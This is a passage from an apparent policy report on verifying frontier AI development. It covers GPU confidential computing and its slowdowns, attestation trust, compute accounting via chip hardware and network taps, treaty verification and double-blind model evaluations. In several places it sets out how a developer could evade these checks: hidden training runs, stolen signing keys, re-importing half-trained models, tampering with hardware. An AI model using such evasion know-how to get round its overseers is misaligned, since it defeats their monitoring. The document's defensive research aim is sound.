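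Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100 by trying to read about 4.2 million addresses through which a machine's operator normally controls the GPU. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero. With it on, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%, but Nvidia hasn't published what most of these addresses are for. The researchers also found that some commands were sent to the GPU with their contents encrypted but their bookkeeping data exposed. An attacker could change that data and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers could not assess the route that ordinary GPU programs use, because its software is closed. They reported the problems to Nvidia. What they could not inspect may matter to a regulator as much as the flaws they found, because even specialists with direct access to the hardware could not check everything.

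### From one GPU to many

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which introduced confidential computing on a single GPU. To use several Hopper GPUs at once, the operator has to assign the whole connected group to one customer and treat the links between them as private. Hopper's successor, Blackwell, encrypts those links and supports confidential computing on up to eight GPUs. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) describe how the operator of a Blackwell B300 system can split the eight GPUs into smaller groups for different customers. When they ran two customers at once, with two GPUs each, each customer could see only its own.

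The groups share a set of switches, and the operator runs a program called Fabric Manager that controls where the switches send traffic. A customer can check the attestation of its virtual machine and of each GPU, but not which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator configured it, or what routes it programmed into the switches. Customers with a single GPU don't have this problem. The newer hardware protects more of the machine, but it also gives the operator a new role that nobody can verify.

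Nvidia says its next platform, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. The CC Summit (2026) programme lists a June talk by Nvidia on the challenge of attesting all these chips and switches as one system. Large training runs use many racks, and confidential mode limits how Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs exchange data between machines. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that it blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network, so data going to another machine has to pass through the processors at both ends. They didn't measure how much this slows the work, so a regulator can't use their results to estimate how much attestation would slow a frontier training run.

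### How much it slows the work

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic itself. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in this mode multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. Measured performance losses are larger for whole workloads, ranging from about 1% to almost 40%.

Two other groups measured the older H100. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a loss of 4–8%, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a loss about twice as large or larger. The table gives the 2026 results. Its losses are in throughput (tokens produced per second), except in the last two rows.

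| Benchmark | Hardware | Workload | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Nvidia | B300 system | Qwen3.5-397B, 14 combinations of load and input length | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B at a low, fixed request rate | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 13.0% |
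| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model | 27.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software, long answers | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13% longer per step |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same training with 8-bit numbers | 24% longer per step |

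(Wang and colleagues report their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed.) Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, which is near the top of its own range. The average loss over its 14 tests is just under 4%. Yin and Wang had the B300 for a limited time and ran most tests only once, so the smaller differences they found could be noise.

Most of the variation comes from how often the processor and the GPU have to communicate. A model writes one token at a time, and for every token the processor sends the GPU a series of small jobs. Confidential mode encrypts these instructions, which adds about 12 microseconds to each job however small it is. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 jobs per step:

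185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The step had taken 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode, so each step became about 50% slower. Serving more users at once spreads the same delay over more tokens. Bundling the jobs helps even more. In an artificial test with 181 jobs per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the jobs separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them in one bundle.

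The worst losses in the table have a related cause. Serving software normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate thread and, with other patches, brought the loss on a single GPU below 1% in most tests. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss on one model by changing a single setting. An operator may therefore have to modify its software to get the low figures.

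The slowdown in training is harder to fix because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links. Encryption makes these links 11–18% slower, and patching the serving software doesn't change that. GPUs also exchange a lot of data when they read a prompt together, but much less when they write the answer. On MiniMax-M2.7, the slowdown was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens.

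Faster hardware may not reduce the loss. With the same model and software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on a slower Blackwell chip and about 26% on the B300. The B300 finishes its calculations sooner, so the crossings take up a larger share of its time.

### The parties an outsider has to trust

An outsider who relies on attestation has to trust four parties, although one company may play several of the roles:

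- The chip makers, usually Intel or AMD for the processor and Nvidia for the GPU. They control the certificates and write the closed firmware, and Nvidia also supplies the reference values for its GPUs. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for running safety tests in enclaves, acknowledges that this dependency remains. It could be a serious obstacle in a treaty, since a foreign state that doubts an American developer would have to rely on American chip makers.
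- The authors of the software inside the enclave. Together with the hardware, this software is the trusted computing base, and a flaw in any layer can expose the data even when every measurement matches.
- Whoever checks the signature. A verifier can do this itself, but Nvidia offers a service that does it, and in the Gemini pilot Google's own services signed and verified the report. A verifier who sees only the verdict has to trust the service.
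- The operator of the machines, usually a cloud company or the developer itself.

Enclaves are meant to take the operator off this list. Trask and colleagues argue that an operator could cheat only by colluding with the hardware manufacturer, and that a user who thinks this unlikely can be very confident in the result. But the operator still has physical access to the machine and can shut it down. On a shared B300 system, it also controls the switches that connect the GPUs.

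### When the owner of the building is the suspect

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat attestation on Intel, AMD and Nvidia systems, as SecurityWeek reported. An operator willing to tamper with its own hardware may therefore be able to defeat attestation without the manufacturer's help.

The vendors don't regard this as a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix. AMD isn't entirely consistent, though. In December 2025 it released firmware updates for a different flaw that also required physical access, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that flaw is outside its threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand. According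 to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model includes an attacker who taps the connection to the GPU or unplugs it, but not one who opens up the chip.

This position is reasonable for the customers the vendors had in mind. A hospital that rents computers from a large cloud company mainly worries about hackers, other customers and perhaps a dishonest administrator. The company keeps its data centres locked, and it would lose a lot of business if customers caught it tampering with servers to read their files.

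Verification often reverses the situation, because a developer that trains a model in its own data centre controls access to the building. It can work on the machines unobserved for months, and it could gain far more from a false claim about a frontier model than a cloud company would from a hospital's files. Under a treaty, the hardware's owner might be a state with its own chip laboratories. Renting from a separate cloud company helps, but less if that company has invested in the developer or built the model itself.

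A stolen key would be especially damaging because its signatures would look genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that if a chip reports its location, anyone who extracts its private key can make it appear to be somewhere else. A false statement about software, signed with a stolen key, would also pass a signature check. The manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft.

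Someone other than the prover therefore has to control or watch the hardware, at least when the stakes make tampering worthwhile. The machines could be kept in a neutral building, or monitored by inspectors and cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates attestation to regulators on AI chips as still needing research and development. It also cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that the cryptography built into a chip can't be updated, so the owner would have to replace the chip if the method became obsolete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes relying less on the chips by recording the traffic that enters and leaves the data centre.

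## Can all the computing in a data centre be accounted for?

A proof of training cannot reveal a second run that the developer leaves out of the log. To rule one out, the verifier has to know what every chip was doing at all times. Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, call this compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computing the chips did in total and checks whether the declared jobs account for nearly all of it.

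### Balancing the books

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 830,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish it in three and a half days.

The same cluster has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose the declared jobs account for 6.3 million of them, and the owner attributes the other 900,000 to repairs and idle time. That may be true, but 900,000 chip-hours are enough to train the whole model in secret. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a gap of 1.2% of the month's chip-hours would be enough.

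A developer can also account for all of its computing and still give a false account. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing for inference and 20% for training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. A cloud company might notice this from the way the chips are connected, but a developer with its own data centre has no cloud company watching.

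Even if the declared jobs are genuine, the verifier has to judge how long they should have taken. Suppose the verifier accepts a rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, but the developer has actually reached 5 × 10¹⁴. Each declared run then takes about 670,000 chip-hours instead of 830,000, and after four runs the developer has saved enough chip-hours for a fifth, undeclared run.

The verifier could protect itself by assuming that the developer is very efficient, but an honest developer with slower software would then have hours it couldn't explain. According to Baker and colleagues, chips achieve anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest the verifier could help slower developers tune their software, although this would mean sharing technology with a possible rival.

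Electricity meters provide a second estimate of the computing done. The verifier multiplies the energy the chips used by the number of operations they do per unit of energy. That ratio depends on the number format, how often the chips fetch data from memory, and even the weather. For example, the speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3. Chips also repeat some calculations during training because this can be quicker than fetching the stored results. A developer could pass off secret work as these repeats. Rules could prevent this by limiting repeats, but the limits would slow honest training.

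The verifier could also compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. It is not yet clear whether a developer could run the job in fewer chip-hours and still imitate that pattern.

### Six approaches

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four parts. It has to check that the declared jobs really happened as described, that they followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A rational cheat will go for whichever part is weakest, so excellent meters are of little use if the developer can put its chips in an unlisted building. They describe six approaches, each of which would cover all four parts:

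| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of what they ran | The verifier may not trust the chip maker, and fixing a flaw may require new chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, and the verifier looks for traffic that the declared jobs don't explain | The most thorough taps need redesigned networking hardware |
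| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared jobs | The estimates have wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff meet the verifier regularly and can report violations in private | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews | The verifier looks for inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states can't easily check the findings |

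The three approaches that rely on people could start soonest. Projects on this scale need a lot of staff, which makes them harder to keep secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. But this protection weakens as AI takes over more of the engineering.

The technical approaches need much more preparation. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices avoid that expense, but precise accounting might require one for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified. They still expect that cheats could get round the technical approaches until engineers have built real systems and tested them with attacks.

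One proposal for finding hidden data centres is to track AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, and to inspect random samples. Chips that manufacturers have already sold would be harder to trace.

The approaches are also aimed only at computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The 830,000 chip-hours in the example amount to only 2,000 chips working for 17 days, so a run of that size could go undetected even if everything worked as planned. The problem will grow as chips and algorithms improve, because training a model of a given ability will take less computing. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't hold back a particular capability indefinitely. It could still give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build them.

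### A second processor beside the chip

Estimating a chip's work from its electricity use is imprecise, and the chip's own records are only as trustworthy as the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a compromise called flexHEG. Engineers would seal an AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor", which would monitor all data and instructions going in and out. It could check on the spot whether the chip was following a rule and sign a certificate, so the developer's data would never have to leave the enclosure. The guarantee processor's design would ideally be open source, so that anyone could inspect it.

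Petrie and Aarne show how these processors could count the operations in a run spread over many chips. Each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that could have contributed to its data, and sends the list along with any result. A single running total would count some operations twice. If chip A does 2,000 operations and passes its result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and passes it back, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true total is 3,000. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

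A developer could still try to evade the limit by stopping just below it, exporting the half-trained model, and bringing it back as ordinary data with an operation count of zero. As a remedy, an auditor could vouch for incoming data, or the data centre could delay it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months.

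The enclosure has to stop the owner from bypassing the processor. A fine electrical mesh in its walls could detect drilling and trigger a voltage surge that destroys the chip. The same hardware could also block forbidden work. This creates a risk of abuse, so changes to its rules could require approval from several parties. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. If the aim is only to detect cheating, visible marks of tampering may be enough, because an owner would struggle to open thousands of enclosures without an inspector finding one that had been opened.

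Time is a problem too. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data-centre construction. But they estimate that if manufacturers built it into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older ones in frontier training. Replacing the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, might be quicker. Some cloud companies already swap in cards of their own design.

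### Watching the cables

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes to leave the AI chips alone and monitor the cables instead. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, assumes the hardest case, in which the prover and the verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world. The system would work like this:

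1. A network tap on the fibre-optic cable leaving a group of servers copies all the traffic. It hashes the traffic in chunks, without interpreting it, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which would reveal a tap that was sending out anything else. It stores the traffic and records which hashes belong to which job.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
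4. The prover takes the matching data to an isolated room in its own data centre. Computers there check the data against the hashes, rerun the job and look for violations of the rules.
5. If the computers agree, they release a very short result to both sides.

The verifier can recheck old traffic with better software, so a cheat has to worry about what future checks might find. The tap can be very simple. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that inspectors could physically examine the tap's logic if it only collected evidence and left the analysis to other machines.

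The two sides don't have to trust any of the same chips. The isolated room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the sets receive the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their results match. A single rigged computer could block a result but couldn't change it. Because blocking could be used to send a signal out of the room, the two sides would agree in advance on how many blocked results to tolerate.

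Both sides must trust some of the optical parts, but these contain no electronics. The simplest device for copying a signal is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Chips are far harder to check. Cankaya points out that researchers have hidden a malicious circuit in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. In three decades of work, nuclear arms-control researchers have built mutually trusted electronics only for extremely simple tasks.

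Rerunning a large model still takes powerful chips, which the verifier may not trust. In Cankaya's design, a simple device that the verifier does trust gives the powerful chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer. A rigged chip therefore can't copy that answer and has to do the calculation.

The system suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can answer users as a closed group, and little more than text and files has to cross the tapped cable. Chips that are training a model constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the verifier would have to draw its boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster cables inside it. Engineers are still studying whether simple optical splitters would work on those cables.

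A prover might also hide a model inside the boundary. As an optional defence, Cankaya proposes filling all the memory with random data from the verifier and then asking for samples of that data. If the machine can produce them quickly enough, it has no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours. The prover might also try to send results out by radio or through the power lines. Filters and jamming could reduce this leakage but not eliminate it, and Cankaya aims to keep it below a few thousand bits a second.

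Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these design targets. Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in the draft, which leaves basic questions open, such as how to install and power the taps securely and how much of a data centre's outgoing traffic anyone could reproduce.

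If zero-knowledge proofs become practical enough, they could replace the isolated room. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. The fleet handles 17 billion requests a day, so almost 5 million a day could still break the rules.

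### Cheating or malfunction?

Cankaya's design doesn't try to make cheating impossible. Like Shavit, it assumes a prover that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it, known as a covert adversary. This makes defence much cheaper, because the cheat has to escape every check and the verifier needs to catch it only once. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

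If a secret model were worth $10 billion to a state and exposure would cost it $50 billion in sanctions and lost trade, any chance of detection above 20% should deter it. The argument fails if the state thinks the model would give it a decisive military advantage, which might outweigh any realistic penalty. It also doesn't apply to a state that openly leaves the agreement and keeps its chips.

Detection is also less clear-cut than the formula implies. When a rerun doesn't match the record, the cause could be a secret job, a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even if only one honest job in a million failed by accident, the verifier would have several false alarms daily. A cheat could then dismiss a real violation as another glitch, but the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every glitch as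 a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

The draft proposes testing the system until both sides know what its ordinary faults look like, and agreeing beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations. It leaves the content of those investigations to later work. That content may be the hardest part to settle, because the final stages would probably require the prover to reveal the secrets the system is meant to protect.

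### What people have built

Many of the parts needed to account for a data centre's computing exist, some in other industries. Cankaya notes that Frankfurt's stock exchange has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. In AI, Hausenloy and Li have built an inspector, based on Anthropic's Claude, that judges from measurements such as power and memory use whether chips are training a model or running one. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that measures power.

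Tests of whole systems are only beginning. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from mid-2026, describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that combines network taps with DiFR, the statistical method for checking a rerun when the numbers don't match exactly. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, which should make the results more credible than a vendor's own demonstration. The post gives no results from either project, so it offers no evidence of how often such a system would catch a hidden run or raise a false alarm.

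### Can states verify each other?

Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, doubts in *Regulating AI Development* that such systems could restrain AI development internationally. Koonin compares AI with nuclear weapons, which take large plants and rare materials to make and shake the ground when tested, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has something to inspect. Biological weapons are harder to detect but still leave some traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. In Koonin's view, AI leaves no such traces, because the chips are on general sale, the methods are public, anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and outsiders can't tell a training run from the computing for a weather forecast.

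This is a strong argument against relying on satellites, but Koonin overstates how easily someone could hide the training of a large model. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in Koonin's example on 2 trillion tokens, at the chip speed used earlier, would take about 580,000 chip-hours, or 67 years on a single chip in a bedroom. Someone who rented thousands of chips instead, as in the example, would be very visible to the cloud company, if not to a foreign government. Koonin's argument is much stronger for small jobs, such as fine-tuning a model that anyone can download.

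Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic because they expect the inspected state to cooperate. They agree that outsiders can't reliably learn what a state's computers are doing without its help, and they judge that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today. But they think such rules could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. One way would be to install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and analyse secret data in a shared data centre, built for the purpose and checked by both sides. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons, however, to remain limited.

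They reached this view under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties have to cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. These assumptions make the conclusion more robust, but it is still a forecast about equipment that engineers have yet to prove in use.

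Better equipment also wouldn't answer Koonin's other objection, that states break agreements when keeping them becomes burdensome. The temptation to break an AI treaty would be unusually strong, because AI brings military power as well as medicines and economic growth. Koonin expects open societies to comply and authoritarian ones to cheat, so the treaty would hold back the wrong side. Harack and colleagues reply, in effect, that verification changes what states are willing to sign. They point to the new ways of checking missiles that helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

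Monitoring works only while the state being inspected lets the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, but someone then has to impose consequences for refusing. Koonin argues that nuclear controls succeeded only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. They would find it much harder to pressure China, and it is not obvious who would pressure the United States.

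## How can an auditor run secret tests on a secret model?

Even a perfect account of a data centre's computing wouldn't show how a model behaves. To find that out, an outsider has to test the model, but the developer doesn't want to reveal the model and the tester doesn't want to reveal the tests.

### What each side could lose

A tester that sends its questions to a developer may not be able to use them again, because a model trained on them can score well from memory. Trask and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and others showing that scores are inflated more when more material leaks and when the model is larger. Testers therefore hold questions back. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* *Ensuring mutual privacy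 is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, whose organisers tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and kept the fully private one away from the company's servers. The paper adds that a tester may also want to hide its scoring method, because a developer that knows the measure can train for it.

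The developer's main worry is that the weights will leak. They are expensive to produce, and a criminal who obtained them could run the model without the company's safeguards. The model's design is also valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a company that reveals its methods gives away a significant lead. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal something about its architecture.

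Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. They have a mutual privacy problem when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In words, each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

The public can't judge whether secret questions are any good, so it has to trust the tester more, even if it doesn't have to trust the developer as much. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that proprietary tests also depend on the continued goodwill of their owners.

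### Revealing only the answer

Structured transparency is a framework from 2020 for letting organisations use each other's data without sharing it. The aim is to reveal only the answer to an agreed question. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has spent years building software for this purpose. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the software as a combination of several older privacy techniques, including secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs.

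In the classic example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short program that reads two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program, then send in their balances.

An enclave normally protects a customer from the cloud company. In this example it also protects two customers from each other, but only because both have read the program. Testing a model is harder because parts of the program are secret too. The developer's inference code reveals the model's design, and the auditor's code may reveal how the auditor scores the answers.

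A test's output can reveal too much about the model. A score of 92 out of 100 reveals almost nothing about the model's billions of weights, but a list of its internal values for every question could help someone reconstruct it. So the two sides have to agree on what may leave the enclave as well as what runs inside it.

### The double-blind protocol

Trask and colleagues call their method double-blind evaluation. OpenMined's PySyft software manages the exchange, which goes as follows:

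1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents and starts an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both request an attestation and check which software the enclave is running.
3. Each side can upload a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs as the real one. The other side uses the mock to write and test its code. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
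4. Each side uploads its real weights or questions, along with its code. It can black out the secret parts of the code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.
7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the key to its encrypted memory.

The blacked-out code is a problem because nobody should approve a program without knowing what it might do. Even the most secret AI program is made of elementary operations that are public, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Only the way the developer combines them is secret. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list, which includes adding arrays but not opening a network connection. The evaluator still doesn't know what the hidden lines calculate, but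 it knows that they can't send its questions anywhere.

The same rule applies to the evaluator's hidden code. However, the evaluator receives the result, so its code could in principle use ordinary arithmetic to copy a few weights into something that looks like a score. A developer can prevent this by restricting the form of the result, for example to a single whole-number percentage, which can carry less than one byte of information.

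### Two pilots

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried an early version with public stand-ins for their secrets. GPT-2 replaced an Anthropic model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced the institute's questions. The test ran on an H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing, reading and approving code. The researcher running the test could see the model's whole architecture. This was harmless with GPT-2, but a developer would not allow it with a current model.

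The next pilot used real secrets. Google announced it in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), a post published on 27 August 2026 alongside a technical paper. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google DeepMind model with secret weights, and it ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. It was over a year old by the time of the announcement, as Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates it to June 2025.

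The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the first test. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its staff score them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with private prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

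In the paper's overview of the method, the enclave releases only aggregate results, but AVERI received the model's individual answers. These answers revealed more about the model than a score would have, though no more than an ordinary user sees.

The paper describes the set-up but gives no benchmark scores and doesn't measure how much the enclave slowed the model. Its estimate of a slowdown of less than 5% comes from a 2023 Nvidia post, but later benchmarks of Nvidia's enclaves found losses from about 1% to almost 40%. The pilot is mainly evidence that a large developer and two testers were willing to put real secrets into the same machine, which the 2024 trial couldn't show. It isn't evidence that Gemini is safe, and a high score wouldn't have been either. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark means only that the test found no critical weaknesses.

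The evidence also comes from the participants. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the lead author lists both Google and OpenMined. The paper reports no attempt by a hostile team to steal the prompts or the weights from the running system.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues admit three gaps. Gemini's inference code used some of Google's proprietary routines, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confine it to the approved list. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it. But the list was the reason to believe that hidden code couldn't send the questions out. For these routines, AVERI had to trust Google or hope that the rest of the enclave's software would block any attempt to send them.

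Another gap concerns the enclave's operating system. Google publishes its source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build needs a private signing key, so nobody else can make an identical copy and compare the hashes. AVERI could confirm that the enclave had loaded the version Google named, but it had to trust Google and the validators that this version came from the published code.

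Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report. If they had approved a false report, AVERI could have unknowingly sent its prompts to a machine running different software.

All three gaps weaken the testers' protection against Google, and none makes it easier for a tester to read Google's weights. Google also owned the machines. The argument that a cloud company could cheat only by colluding with the chip maker is less reassuring when that company built the model under test. The roles were better separated in 2024, when an Anthropic stand-in model ran in Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation.

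How much this matters depends on what the tester fears. The most ordinary danger is that prompts accidentally end up in a log that someone later uses for training. The pilot protected well against that, because the prompts never passed through Google's usual systems in readable form. To steal the prompts deliberately, Google would have had to tamper with its own software or hardware, which is much harder than reading a log. But AVERI had no independent way to rule out such tampering. It would have been better protected if the test had run in another company's cloud, with an attestation report that AVERI could check itself.

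### Other ways to run the test

The alternatives differ mainly in which side has to trust the other:

| Arrangement | Who could misuse the questions? | Who could misuse the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer promises not to log the questions | The developer | Nobody new |
| The developer hands over the weights | Nobody new | The auditor |
| The auditor works at the developer's offices | The developer, if they run on its machines | An auditor who can smuggle them out |
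| Both sides use an enclave | Anyone who can defeat the enclave | Anyone who can defeat the enclave |
| The developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof | The developer | Nobody new |

Promises and contracts are inexpensive and work for a model of any size. Isaac and colleagues say such arrangements have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. That may be true, but a tester would have trouble detecting a breach. Brundage and colleagues add that the contracts are usually custom-made, that the public rarely sees their terms, and that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

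If a developer hands over a model's weights, the tester can run the model on its own computers and keep the tests secret from the developer. Testers already do this routinely with models whose weights can be downloaded. But Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

For on-site work, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This works for documents and code, but it doesn't protect secret questions once the auditor types them into the developer's computer.

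*Attestable Audits* adds a result that the public can check, which the Gemini pilot lacked. Its enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to a single score, and publishes the statement in a public log. In the Gemini pilot, only AVERI could read the answers, so everyone else has to trust AVERI's scoring. A public log could also discourage companies from cheating by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading company had done this with 27 private versions on a public leaderboard. If every test were logged, outsiders could see the results for the other 26 versions.

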